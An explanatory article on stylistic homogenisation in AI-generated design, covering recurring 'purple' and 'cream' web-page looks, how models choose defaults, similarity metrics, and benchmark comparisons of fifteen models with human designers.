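# Stylistic homogenisation in AI-generated design

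## What does it mean for AI-generated design to be homogeneous?

Stylistic homogenisation is a fall in the variety of a set of works, regardless of how good each one is. AI models now produce many web pages, slides, pictures and stories, and critics complain that much of this work looks or reads alike. Whether they are right depends partly on which works one compares and what one compares them with.

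Suppose a bakery, a clinic and a bank each ask Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's language model, for a landing page without specifying colours or type. All three are likely to get a cream background, serif headings and a terracotta accent. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, describes this look as a "consistent default house style". Anthropic concedes that the style suits hospitality but is a poor fit for healthcare and financial technology, so it may work for the bakery but not for the clinic or the bank.

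In design, a brief is the request that states what a design must do. A default is the choice a model makes when the brief leaves that choice open, and a house style is a set of defaults that recurs across one model's work, such as a palette with a typeface. Rajasekaran (2025) writes in *Prompting for frontend aesthetics* that Claude "defaults to safe choices" unless the user encourages it to do otherwise. Defaults can also come from the platform on which a model is used. Many people now build websites by "vibe coding", describing the site in ordinary language and letting a model write the code. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) point out in *One Tool, One Taste?* that vibe-coding platforms add their own templates, components and themes.

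Two more terms describe looks rather than their makers. A stock aesthetic is a ready-made look that people or models apply to many subjects and that reveals little about any of them. Genre pastiche is the imitation of a genre's surface features when nothing about the work's subject calls for them, as when a new bakery's page is styled like a Victorian tea merchant's. The same page can be an example of both.

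Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, define design homogenisation more narrowly, as convergence on an average, dominant aesthetic. That definition leaves out convergence on an unusual style, which should also count. If every bank in the country adopted the same eccentric page, variety would fall even though none of them had moved towards the average.

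### Four comparisons

A researcher can give one model the same brief many times and measure how much the answers differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) did this with text, giving each of 25 language models the same 100 open-ended requests fifty times. A model whose answers vary little is less useful to people who rerun a prompt to get something new.

Or the researcher can keep the model and change the brief, as with the bakery, the clinic and the bank. Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026), in *Design Creativity Bench*, wrote 80 interface tasks in two versions each. Both versions had the same goal, such as an account settings page, but the product and its content differed. They call the average difference between a model's two designs its creative range. (The researchers work for Kombai, a company that sells AI design tools.)

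Designs can also be compared across models given the same brief. Rusia and colleagues gave all 160 briefs to fifteen models and measured each model's originality, which they define as how far its designs are from those of other companies' models. Jiang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with text. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

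Finally, researchers can collect the work of many people who use AI. Boussioux and colleagues studied 73 websites that graduate students had built, each for a different real business. Most were presumably made with the vibe-coding platform Lovable, which the assignment strongly recommended. This comparison comes closest to what a person sees when browsing the web, but it is the hardest to interpret because so much varies at once. The students also shared an instructor, example sites and a marking scheme, and the study has no matching set of sites made without AI. It can therefore show that the sites resemble one another, but not how much of the resemblance comes from the tool.

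A set of designs can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. Take two imaginary models, A and B, and two briefs:

| | A for the bakery | A for the bank | B for the bakery | B for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model has its own look | cream | cream | black | black |
| Each trade has its own look | cream | blue | cream | blue |

In the upper row, the two models produce different designs from each other, but each repeats the same design for every brief. In the lower row, the designs change with the brief, but both models produce the same one each time, so a customer gains nothing by switching from A to B. Each row contains two designs, each used twice, so counting distinct designs doesn't distinguish the two cases.

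Something like the upper row occurs in practice. Rusia and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 0.646 for originality, the highest of the fifteen models, and 0.472 for creative range, the lowest, on a scale where 0 means that two designs are the same and 1 means that they have nothing in common. Its pages look different from other models' pages but fairly similar to each other. The two rankings had no detectable relation across the fifteen models.

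How alike AI-made designs become as a whole depends on both quantities and on how many people use each model. If model *i* makes a share *s*<sub>i</sub> of all designs, then two designs picked at random come from the same model with probability *p*, the sum of the squared shares. Rusia and colleagues estimate the expected difference between a new design and a typical existing one as

*p* × creative range + (1 − *p*) × originality.

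They put *p* at about 0.1, based on usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. This gives GPT-6 Astra an expected difference of 0.63. If one model came to make nearly everything, *p* would approach 1, and its difference from its rivals would barely affect the expected difference. The estimate is rough because OpenRouter counts tokens rather than designs and misses everyone who goes to a provider directly. The formula also applies a difference measured on identical briefs to designs that will mostly answer different ones.

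The human designs in this benchmark score 0.902 for creative range, far above any of the fifteen models. But several designers produced them, so the benchmark compares a model that has a house style with a group of people, and it does not measure how much individual designers repeat themselves. A single design studio would be a closer match, since it may well have a house style too.

### Quality and variety

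Variety is a property of a set of designs, so it cannot be judged from a single work the way quality can. Three pages can all be excellent and still share the same design, which a viewer would notice only by comparing them.

Rusia and colleagues checked each design against a list of yes-or-no criteria. For example, a mortgage application had to show a purchase price of exactly $420,000 and a control for moving to the next step. All fifteen models met more than 90% of their criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 met 99.2%, slightly more than the human designers' 98.0%, but ranked thirteenth of fifteen for originality. A client who commissions one page from it would have little to complain about on this measure. The measure is limited, though, because the criteria for the mortgage form concern content, controls and correct sums, and a dull page could meet them all.

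A model can also produce original designs that miss many of the benchmark's criteria. Seed 1.6 Flash, which was added to the benchmark later, scored 0.810 for originality, above the human designers' 0.764, but met only 73.7% of the criteria. The benchmark does not establish why its pages were so different. One possible reason is that they left out elements the other designs included. Variety is worth having among designs that do their job, but a variety score alone does not measure whether they do.

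An unusual page is not always better. Boussioux and colleagues cite earlier research in which people liked typical designs more at first sight and came to prefer atypical ones only after repeated exposure. They also distinguish atypicality, how far one work is from the rest of its set, from diversity, how spread out the whole set is. A set of ninety-nine nearly identical pages and one very different page contains a highly atypical work but has almost no diversity.

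Some resemblance is expected, since a login form needs fields for a name and a password. But a brief can leave many choices open even after it fixes the necessities. Rusia and colleagues examined a screen on which a clinic's administrator assigns roles to staff. The brief fixed the navigation, colours and components, yet they could still list 51 defensible structures for the screen. They then had a language model judge how conventional each design decision was. With those judgements as weights, two independent designers would choose the same structure about 3% of the time. The weights are guesses, and real designers might agree more often. Even so, the example makes it hard to argue that models converge because the task permits only one sensible answer.

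### How a model makes a page or a picture

A language model writes a web page the same way it writes a letter, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, which for Claude averages about 3.5 English characters according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model uses the brief and everything written so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The model writes HTML for the page's content and structure, CSS for its colours, type and spacing, and often JavaScript for the parts that respond to the user. A browser turns this code into the page that the user sees.

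The code generally has to specify a colour even if the brief doesn't. Shin and colleagues, who tried six vibe-coding tools and reviewed accounts of their use, describe this as the stage where the model turns a vague request into a definite layout, palette and content. Early choices also affect later ones. Once the stylesheet has a cream background, dark brown text becomes much more likely than white, so a few tokens near the top of the file can lead to a whole house style.

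Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable options. The model gives each option a raw score. As the programming site Real Python explains, the software divides these scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. The conversion raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to each divided score and scales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the next token must name a background colour, and cream has a score of 2 and navy a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, cream gets 88% and navy 12%. At a temperature of 2 the split is 73 to 27, and at 0.5 it is 98 to 2.

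A higher temperature makes rare choices less rare but doesn't change the order of likelihood, so no setting will make navy the most likely choice. It also makes wrong tokens more likely, and one misplaced bracket can spoil a page. When Jiang and colleagues used a temperature of 2 and filtered out the least likely tokens, most pairs of answers to the same request were still very similar. Users of some models can no longer change the temperature. According to Real Python, Anthropic accepts only a temperature of 1 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

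The raw scores come from training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Post-training, which covers all later training, changes the scores. It includes fine-tuning on further examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank two or more outputs and the model is trained to produce outputs like the ones they ranked higher. If raters preferred cream pages, cream's score might rise from 2 to 4, which would raise its share from 88% to 98% at a temperature of 1. Researchers dispute how much of the sameness in real models comes from post-training.

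Image generators often work differently. A diffusion model, a common type, is trained to remove noise from captioned pictures. To make a new picture, the software starts with random noise, and the model removes a little at each step, guided by a numerical version of the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so chance enters at the start rather than at every word. Many of these systems also have a guidance setting, which ties the picture more closely to the prompt and tends to reduce variety. Other generators build a picture from tokens, much as a language model builds a text.

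### Computing similarity

People can't compare thousands of pages by eye, so researchers use a separate model to turn each work into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image or a text. Works that the model treats as alike get similar embeddings. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction as vectors. To calculate it, they multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results, and divide the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths.

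Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and few of them have a plain meaning. A simplified embedding might have only two, one for the warmth of a page's colours and one for how crowded the page is. Suppose the bakery's page is (4, 3) and the clinic's is (3, 4). The products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and each list has length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The bank's page is cold and crowded, at (−3, 4), and its similarity to the bakery's page is (−12 + 12)/25 = 0. A page at (8, 6), twice as warm and twice as crowded as the bakery's, would have a similarity to it of exactly 1, because cosine similarity ignores length.

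A similarity score depends on which differences the embedding captures. Rusia and colleagues took pieces of web pages and changed either their surface, such as the colour theme, wording or spacing, or their structure, by deleting or reordering elements. With a general-purpose embedding from Google, the typical similarity to the original was 0.980 after a surface edit and 0.966 after a structural one. The surface edit scored closer to the original than the structural edit in 64.5% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The researchers therefore trained an extra layer to detect structural changes and compared pages piece by piece. When three reviewers judged which of two pairs of designs was more alike, the new score matched their pooled verdict in 82.5% of cases. The reviewers agreed with one another 85% of the time.

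A low average similarity can also hide groups of near-identical designs. If ten pages consist of five copies each of two completely different designs, their average similarity is only 0.44. For this reason, Boussioux and colleagues also compared each site with its nearest neighbour, the site most similar to it. The average similarity between pairs of student sites was 0.23, but the typical site had a similarity of 0.49 to its nearest neighbour.

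These scores cannot be compared directly across studies. In Jiang and colleagues' data, fifty answers by one model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers drawn at random from different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, partly because answers to the same request share a topic. The student websites were scored with a different embedding, and Boussioux and colleagues warn that nobody has yet calibrated their scores against human judgement, so 0.49 does not mean "49% alike". Even on the same texts, two measures can rank models differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares 38 models by how much each model's answers differ in meaning and by how poorly they compress together, which tests for shared wording and patterns. In 115 of 703 pairings, the two measures rank the two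 models in opposite order.

Whether the pages for the bakery, the clinic and the bank count as homogeneous can depend on the measure. In Design Creativity Bench, colour makes up a tenth of the similarity score and page layout makes up the rest. Three pages in the same cream and terracotta would therefore count as quite different if their layouts differed, though their owners might disagree if they saw the pages side by side.

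## Which looks keep recurring, and where did they come from?

Most complaints about AI-made web pages concern two looks. Critics described a purple one mainly in 2025 and a cream one in 2026. Parts of the purple look seem to come from templates that people designed before language models could write a usable page, but the cream look is harder to trace.

### The purple look

West writes in *Why Every AI-Built Website Looks the Same (Blame Tailwind's Indigo-500)* that at least two of any three AI-generated landing pages will have a purple gradient. The same pages will have rounded cards with subtle shadows, a grid of three feature boxes with icons, and text in Inter, a sans-serif typeface. They usually open with a large centred headline above one or two buttons.

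In *The web is losing its personality* (2026), design engineer Ahmad Shadeed describes asking Claude to make a web page in one attempt for a financial company called Ledgerly. The page has a small label announcing a new feature, a headline, a sentence of explanation, two buttons and a row of three impressive figures. Shadeed then kept the design and changed the words and colours to make pages for a coffee roaster and a dry cleaner. When the pages are blurred, a visitor can't tell which business each one belongs to. The demonstration shows that the design would suit almost any business, which makes it a stock aesthetic. It doesn't establish that Claude would have given the roaster the same design, because Shadeed made the swap himself.

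Shadeed also lists signs that a model made a page in one attempt. The headline often has a gradient running through its letters and blurred blobs of colour behind it, and it may sharpen into focus as the page loads. A pill-shaped label, often with a rocket emoji, sits above the headline. The text below the headline tends to be a string of negatives, such as "No fluff. No old beans." Shadeed concedes that all of these are valid choices but objects to their overuse. Two other items on his list, cut-off shadows and awkward arrows in drop-down menus, look more like mistakes. They may be better evidence of a page's origin, because a designer would not choose them deliberately.

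Rajasekaran, who works at Anthropic, wrote in October 2025 that Claude often produced simple designs with white and purple backgrounds when given no guidance.

Other observers describe a different look. Humble's *7 Tells that a UI is AI-Generated* starts with neon colours on a dark background, then lists a glow like the northern lights. None of these critics counted pages, and their method is biased. Someone who recognises AI pages by their purple gradients won't notice the AI pages without one, so every page they spot will seem to confirm the rule. Their lists describe looks that exist, but can't establish how common they are.

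### The cream look

The cream look is the house style of Claude Opus 4.8, and the bakery, the clinic and the bank were all likely to get it. Anthropic describes it as having a background close to the colour code #F4F1EA, serif typefaces such as Georgia, Fraunces or Playfair, occasional words in italics, and a terracotta or amber accent. The style appears in slide decks as well as web pages.

Anthropic thinks the look also suits editorial pages and portfolios. Its list of poor fits includes dashboards, developer tools and business software, as well as healthcare and financial technology. Anthropic gives no reasons, but some are easy to guess. Large headings waste room on a dashboard, which has to fit many small figures on one screen. On a page of test results, readers could mistake a rust-coloured accent for a warning.

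A default look can also suit a country badly. In one example from Shin and colleagues, models produced a sparse layout and justified it as a cultural preference, although Japanese web design tends to be dense with information.

Kyle Chayka describes nearly the same cream look in a 2026 New Yorker article, "The A.I.-Design Aesthetic That's Taking Over the Internet". The article is about Claude Design, Anthropic's tool for making slides, web pages and other designs. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Claude Aesthetic*, Chayka lists beige and cream backgrounds, rusty orange accents, and large serif type with italics and highlighting. He adds two features that Anthropic doesn't mention: subheadings with extra space between the letters, and bars of text like a cable-news ticker. He considers the look as noticeable as the overused dashes in AI-written prose. Nielsen (2026), in *The AI Aesthetic*,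 also associates beige, orange and serifs with AI.

There is little doubt that the look exists, since Anthropic and an outside critic describe it in such similar terms. But neither counts how often it appears, and a page can have it without being made by Claude. Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, responded "Well, darn" to the mention of off-white backgrounds and rusty orange accents, apparently because his own site had both. Simson reports in *The vibes are off* that some designers have since moved their sites away from these colours.

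One possible source of the look is the branding of AI companies. In early 2025, the type designer Keya Vadgama asked why these companies were so fond of serifs in *The serif renaissance in AI branding, the typography of Severance*. That was months before Rajasekaran described Claude's pages as white and purple, so the companies' taste for serifs came before the complaints about cream pages.

Vadgama told WIRED for *AI Has Come for Serif Fonts* (2026) that serifs descend from calligraphy and suggest a human hand, which helps a company that worries about frightening people. Ali S. Qadeer, who chairs graphic design at the Ontario College of Art and Design, told WIRED he thinks Claude's brownish background imitates a book page and so gains some of the trust that people place in print. Critics call the result "tasteslop", meaning AI design that tries to look sophisticated.

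These explanations work better for brands than for the pages that models make. If Perplexity, an AI search company, uses a serif typeface on its own site, its designers presumably had a reason, such as reassuring customers that the company employs humans. A bakery doesn't need a serif typeface for that reason.

Still, Claude's brand and its house style are very close. *Claude Design System* (Azencot, 2026) catalogues the brand's standard colours, typefaces and components, including a cream background (#faf9f5), a coral accent (#cc785c) and a serif typeface called Copernicus. In red, green and blue values, each on a scale from 0 to 255, the brand's cream is (250, 249, 245) and the house style's is (244, 241, 234), a difference of at most 11 in any of the three.

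The resemblance may have arisen because Anthropic trained Claude on its own pages, or because the people who judged Claude's designs liked what they saw at work. Both creams may also follow a wider fashion for warm, bookish design. The resemblance alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Deliberate copying could spread the look further, since Azencot's catalogue packages the design system for use with AI coding tools.

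In October 2025, when purple pages were the problem, Rajasekaran recommended the typefaces Playfair Display and Fraunces as alternatives to fonts such as Inter. Both then appeared in Anthropic's description of the Opus 4.8 house style. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* quotes the instructions for Claude Design, which list Fraunces as overused, alongside Inter and Arial. A prompt affects only the request that contains it, so Rajasekaran's guide can't have changed the model directly. It may have done so indirectly if pages made with its help entered later training data, or it may just reflect a taste that Anthropic's staff already shared.

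It is unclear whether newer Claude models have kept the cream. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* warns that the model may settle into a consistent style, which could feel wrong for dashboards or healthcare, but doesn't describe that style. Anthropic also says that giving Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 a general instruction to avoid a colour tends to produce another fixed palette. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* has no section on design defaults, and the overview in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* mentions them only for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, though it covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1. These omissions are weak evidence that the later models have no house style, because most of the guides concentrate on differences from an earlier model and could easily leave out a habit that stayed the same.

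### Flyers

AI-generated flyers are overloaded, unlike the restrained cream web page, but a writer in the magazine Commonweal finds them just as repetitive. The writer describes flyers with six typefaces, giant words next to tiny ones, brushstroke effects, gradients, meaningless icons, flames and confetti.

If both descriptions are right, AI-generated design has no single look. Pages and flyers may each have their own stock style, perhaps because different tools make them or because the examples in the training data differ. The Commonweal complaint is one person's impression, though, and includes no comparison with older flyers. Amateurs made many of the older flyers for school fairs and church suppers, often with the clip art and templates in their word processors, and those could also be ugly and alike.

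### How websites converged before AI

Designers were asking why all websites looked the same well before language models were used to design them. The best evidence on whether sites did look alike is *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design* (Goree, Crandall and colleagues, 2021), which covers sites from 2003 to 2019.

Their main set was the home pages of companies in the Russell 1000, an index of large American corporations. They checked the results against popular sites from Alexa's traffic rankings and sites nominated for the Webby Awards. Together the three sets contained 227,802 images of 10,482 sites. The researchers fetched old copies of each site's code from the Internet Archive, fifteen days apart where possible, and turned each copy into an image. For the most detailed analysis, they used 100 corporate sites with a nearly complete record and compared all 4,950 pairs of sites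 at each date.

They measured the distance between two pages in three ways:

- For colour, they recorded how much of the page each colour filled and calculated the work needed to turn one page's colours into the other's. Changing cream to white takes little work and changing cream to navy takes a lot.
- For layout, software divided each page into nested boxes along its gaps and blocks of solid colour. The distance was the cost of turning one arrangement into the other by adding, removing or changing boxes, with big boxes costing more than small ones.
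- For overall appearance, they trained a neural network to recognise which of the 100 companies a page belonged to, then compared its outputs for the two pages.

The corporate sites became more varied between 2003 and 2007 and more alike afterwards. Average layout distance fell by 44% from 2010 to 2019, and colour distance by 32% from 2008 to 2019. The neural network's measure fell by 30% from 2007 to 2019. The paper's summary gives a more cautious figure of over 30% for the fall in layout distance.

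Because variety had been rising before it fell, measuring from near the peak gives a larger fall than measuring from an earlier year. In the researchers' examples of typical pairs, the average layout distance fell by about 14%, from 4.59 in 2005 to 3.93 in 2016. That comparison also ends three years sooner, so it doesn't contradict the 44% figure, but it suggests that the web was unusually varied in 2010.

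Layouts converged in all three sets of sites, but colours converged only among the corporate sites. Colours grew more varied among the popular sites and stayed roughly as varied as before among the award nominees.

The code of the 100 corporate sites became less alike over the years, which did not fit Goree and colleagues' first suspicion that designers were copying one another's code. But the sites increasingly used the same libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for things like menus, buttons and page grids. The overlap in libraries rose along with visual similarity, with a correlation of 0.77. Two quantities that both rise over a decade will often correlate whether or not one causes the other, so this figure alone is weak evidence that shared libraries made the sites look alike.

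Comparing pairs of sites gives stronger evidence. Two sites that both used Bootstrap, a library from Twitter, tended to have more similar layouts than other pairs, and the association was stronger than for any other library. Pairs that shared certain other libraries, such as SWFObject, which designers used to embed Flash animations, tended to have less similar layouts. So whether sites that share a tool look alike depends on the tool. This comparison isn't conclusive either, because a company that chose Bootstrap may have already wanted a Bootstrap-like page. Only 287 of the 65,703 pairs shared Bootstrap.

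Phones probably played a part as well. The turn towards similarity came in 2007, the year of the first iPhone, and sites looked more alike as more of them added code for mobile screens. The researchers also interviewed eleven experienced web designers, who explained why this might happen. A page now had to rearrange itself for screens of every size, and an unusual layout is hard to make attractive in several arrangements. Two designers recalled that a 2015 change to Google's search ranking had favoured pages that displayed well on phones, which pushed sites in the same direction. Another said that many software engineers without design experience had moved into web design around 2012 to 2014 and relied too much on the defaults of their libraries, which is close to what critics now say about people who vibe-code.

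Some of this convergence made websites better. Visitors already know how to use a familiar menu, and one designer pointed out that a library can include code that helps disabled people use the page. Goree and colleagues decline to say whether the overall trend was good or bad.

Other pressures had little to do with code. Frederick O'Brien blames A/B testing, among other things, in *The Grayscale Problem* (Smashing Magazine, 2025). In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors and keeps the one that performs better. Shops that test the same kinds of page on similar customers may well end up with similar designs. O'Brien compares the result to the loss of colour in cars, an example of products growing alike without the web's influence. A design can also outlive the constraint that produced it. Nielsen recounts that the "hamburger" menu icon, three short horizontal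 lines, spread because phones had small screens, then moved to software where space was less of a problem.

### The indigo button

The best-known explanation for the purple look involves another library, Tailwind CSS, which gives developers short names for styles. Adding "bg-indigo-500" to a button, for example, makes its background a particular shade of indigo. Tailwind's makers also offer Tailwind UI, a collection of ready-made components whose buttons were indigo for years.

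In August 2025, according to West, Tailwind's creator Adam Wathan apologised for this in a post that drew over a million views. GradientsHub's *AI Color Trend* quotes him joking that his choice had led to "every AI generated UI on earth also being indigo". According to GradientsHub, tutorials and open-source projects copied the indigo buttons, their code ended up in the training data of language models, and the models learned that buttons are usually indigo.

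This is plausible, and there is some evidence that models rely heavily on Tailwind. Amplifying's *Styling* reports on 76 answers in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recommended a way to style a project. It chose Tailwind in 52 of them (68%), and custom styles came second with 13. But Tailwind comes with many colours, so a preference for the library doesn't by itself explain the indigo.

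The story also doesn't account for Inter, the three boxes or the centred headline, since it only concerns a button colour. Neither Wathan's joke nor GradientsHub's account includes a count of how often indigo appears in any model's training data. Humble explains neon on black in a similar way, saying it is common in the data because it photographs well and wins votes on Dribbble, a site where designers show their work. Someone could say the same of cream, since plenty of magazines and restaurants use it. This kind of explanation can be fitted equally well to indigo, neon and cream after the fact, so it needs figures to support it.

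### How much of this is AI's doing?

The data in which Goree and colleagues measured convergence end in 2019, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI can't be responsible for that convergence. The layout of the typical AI landing page was also familiar by then, and models that produce it today are continuing a human habit. To illustrate similar layouts in 2016, the researchers show two sites that each have one large element across the top half of the page and very little below it.

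Popular websites were not converging in colour before AI, so if large numbers of new sites now adopt one model's palette, that would be a change of direction. The cream background has some precedent, since off-white backgrounds became more common between 2004 and 2016 in all three sets of sites, at the expense of pure white. But that general shift was much less specific than a particular cream with terracotta accents and a serif headline.

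The speed of the change also suggests that the companies that make the models influence the default look. Claude's typical page was white and purple in October 2025, and Anthropic was describing a cream default for Opus 4.8 by the following year. Existing websites can't have changed nearly as much in that time, so the selection of training data or post-training must have helped to change the default. Twitter had some of the same influence through Bootstrap, but users of an updated library generally still write the rest of the page themselves, whereas an updated model can change a new page's colours, type, layout and wording all at once.

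Shin and colleagues suggest that vibe coding may speed up convergence because people without design training let the model fill in whatever they haven't specified. This is a hypothesis, and they don't compare sites built with and without AI. A fair comparison would have to include sites built from templates as well as those made by designers. A bakery that now asks Claude for a website might once have hired a designer, but it might also have picked a template. Several of the designers Goree and colleagues interviewed said that templates had long let untrained people build good-looking sites. Thousands of businesses could share a template too, but each owner saw a page of alternatives before picking one, whereas a model asked for a landing page will often produce only one design.

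## How alike are the interfaces that different models design?

Models from different companies, given the same brief, design interfaces that resemble each other more than they resemble a human designer's. The most detailed evidence comes from Design Creativity Bench, in which Rusia and colleagues compared fifteen models. On their scale from 0 to 1, two models' designs differ by 0.592 on average, and a human's design differs from a model's by 0.764. However, the comparison with human designs is harder to interpret than it looks, and the scale gives little weight to colour, which critics of the purple and cream pages noticed most.

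The fifteen models come from ten companies. Each of the 160 briefs gives a goal, a kind of product, a brand name and some content. One, for example, is for a mortgage application from a company called Hearthline, with a borrower named Maya Patel. None mentions colours, style or how to organise the information. The models had to write each page as a single file, usually without outside frameworks or images, and all but one ran at their highest reasoning setting.

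The 80 tasks cover six kinds of screen: listings, dashboards, multi-step forms, tables, detail pages and settings. None is a landing page, so the benchmark doesn't directly test the complaints about purple gradients or cream backgrounds on landing pages.

### From two pages to one number

The software first cuts each page into segments. A segment is a container in the page's code that holds at least two visible boxes and covers an area of at least 6,000 pixels, or about 100 by 60 pixels. Typical segments are navigation bars, tables and panels. One segment can sit inside another, and words and icons count only as part of the container around them.

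Next, the software turns a picture of each segment into two embeddings, one from Google's general-purpose model and one from UIClip, a model trained on screenshots of interfaces. Google's embedding counts for more when the segments are smaller than a screen, and UIClip's when they are larger. Both then pass through the extra layer that Rusia and colleagues trained to detect structural changes. With that layer, Google's embedding distinguished surface edits from structural ones in 73.2% of comparisons, up from 64.5%.

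The software then pairs the segments of the two pages so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. It leaves a segment unpaired if no available match reaches a similarity of about 0.45. Each segment has a weight, which starts as the share of the screen it fills. The software multiplies the weight by 0.6 if a visitor has to scroll to see the segment, and by 0.1 if the segment appears only in something like a pop-up. For each pair, it multiplies the smaller of the two weights by the similarity. It then adds up the results and divides by the larger of the two pages' total weights to get a layout similarity.

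Colour enters separately. A language model reads six colours from each page's stylesheet, including those of the background, the main text and the buttons, and a formula compares them. The final similarity is

0.9 × layout similarity + 0.1 × colour similarity,

and the difference between the pages is 1 minus that.

Suppose the bakery's page and the clinic's page each have three segments, with these invented values:

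| Bakery | Clinic | Weight on each page | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation bar | Navigation bar | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Opening banner | Opening banner | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Row of cakes | Booking calendar | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The cakes and the calendar are too different to match. The layout similarity is (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8)/1.0, or 0.49. If both pages use the same colours, the final similarity is 0.9 × 0.49 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.54, and the pages differ by 0.46. Changing the clinic's colours until the colour similarity fell to 0.5 would raise the difference only to 0.51.

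Length can matter much more. Suppose the clinic adds sections further down with a combined weight of 1.0 and no counterpart on the bakery's page. The layout similarity halves and the difference rises to 0.68, although the pages' shared parts haven't changed. Rusia and colleagues limit this effect by capping content below the first screen at half of a page's weight, a limit the clinic's page reaches here. So two pages can score as very different partly because one has much more content.

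### Does the score match what people see?

Rusia and colleagues checked the score against two sets of human labels. For one set, reviewers looked at 100 pairs of generated designs and judged whether the two designs were distinct or one was a rehash of the other. The score separated the two groups with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen rehash had an 85% chance of getting a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen distinct pair. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

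The other set comes from the three reviewers who saw two pairs at a time and picked the pair that was more alike. The score had an AUC of 0.87 on these labels, but that may be slightly too high because the researchers had also used the labels to choose between scoring methods. They had not used the 100 rehash judgements this way, so the AUC of 0.85 on those is the better guide. With either AUC, the score is good enough for averages over thousands of pairs, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction, but not for much confidence about a single pair.

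The reviewers' labels have limits too. Their pooled verdict was a tie in 20 of the 100 two-pair cases, and the researchers left those cases out of the test. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* that professionals' disagreements about creative work reflect real differences in taste, and that researchers shouldn't treat them as error. If they are right, no single similarity score could match every designer's judgement.

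Language models predicted the reviewers' choices better than the embeddings did. The best, xAI's Grok 4.6, agreed with the pooled verdict in 88.5% of the cases where it picked a pair, but the researchers decided against using it. They had edited pages step by step in 18 series, moving each page towards another design or away from its own original. Grok's similarity scores stalled or moved the wrong way in three of the series, while the segment score moved the right way in all 18. Grok 4.6 was also one of the fifteen models being compared, so it would have been judging its own pages.

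Any single score also has to combine different kinds of likeness. *CANVAS* (2025), a benchmark for models that build interfaces with design tools, measures several kinds separately. One measure compares small patches of the two images, another compares predictions of where people will look, and a third compares captions that describe the screens. These measures can show opposite trends for the same design. A page may draw the eye to the same places as another but look quite different in its details, so whether it counts as a copy depends on what the researcher measures.

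### What the fifteen models produced

The main results of Design Creativity Bench are these averages:

| Designs compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Two models from different companies, same brief | 0.592 |
| One model, same goal but different products | 0.581 |
| One model, unrelated tasks | 0.811 |
| A human and a model, same brief | 0.764 |
| Two human designs, same goal but different products | 0.902 |

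Changing the model changes a design about as much as changing the product it is for. If a clinic gives its brief to another company's model, it can expect the new page to differ from the first about as much as the original model's page for a different business would.

The models vary their designs when the task changes, but by this measure less than people vary designs that share a goal. One model's pages for unrelated tasks, such as a settings page and a dashboard, differ by 0.811, while human designs with a shared goal, such as settings pages for different products, differ by 0.902.

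All fifteen models score well below the human figures. Originality ranges from 0.547 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 to 0.646 for GPT-6 Astra, and creative range from 0.472 for Astra to 0.634 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Paying more doesn't reliably produce more variety. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 0.558 for originality and its typical design costs $5.33, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 0.637 at 12 cents a design.

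GPT-6.1 Sol, like GPT-6 Astra, keeps to a layout of its own when the product changes. It ranks third for originality, and the three OpenAI models take the last three places for creative range. The three may share a single style, but their originality scores wouldn't show it, because Rusia and colleagues left out comparisons between models from the same company. A customer who switched from Astra to Sol could therefore get nearly the same page, and the similarity wouldn't lower either model's originality score.

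Astra still leads the benchmark's overall ranking. Half of the overall score comes from how many criteria a design meets and half from variety. Creative range makes up only a tenth of the variety half. If it made up a quarter instead, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would overtake Astra. The published ranking suits a customer who wants a page unlike most other AI-made pages. An agency that plans to use one model for all its clients would care more about creative range.

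Kombai runs a live leaderboard for newer models, and the paper adds 18 models to the original 15. Of the added models, Command A+ has the widest creative range, at 0.753. Seven score above 0.70 for originality, but each of them meets fewer than 84% of its criteria. Only the human designs score above 0.70 and also meet more than 90% of their criteria, so missing content can't explain why the human designs look so unlike the models' pages.

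### How far to trust the human figures

Several designers made the human set, but Rusia and colleagues don't say whether the same designer made both designs in a pair. If different people usually made them, the 0.902 reflects a change of designer as well as a change of product. A fair comparison would then use pairs in which two different models designed for two different products. The paper gives no average for such pairs, but it would probably be higher than 0.581, which would narrow the gap.

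The designers also had public libraries of designs to work from, including Behance, where designers show their portfolios, and Kombai's own gallery. They adapted what they found to the brief. A designer who starts from a different published page each time borrows some variety from those pages. The researchers defend the arrangement as close to how designers work, and a client may not care where the variety comes from. But the models received only the brief, so the study compares models working alone with people using a library.

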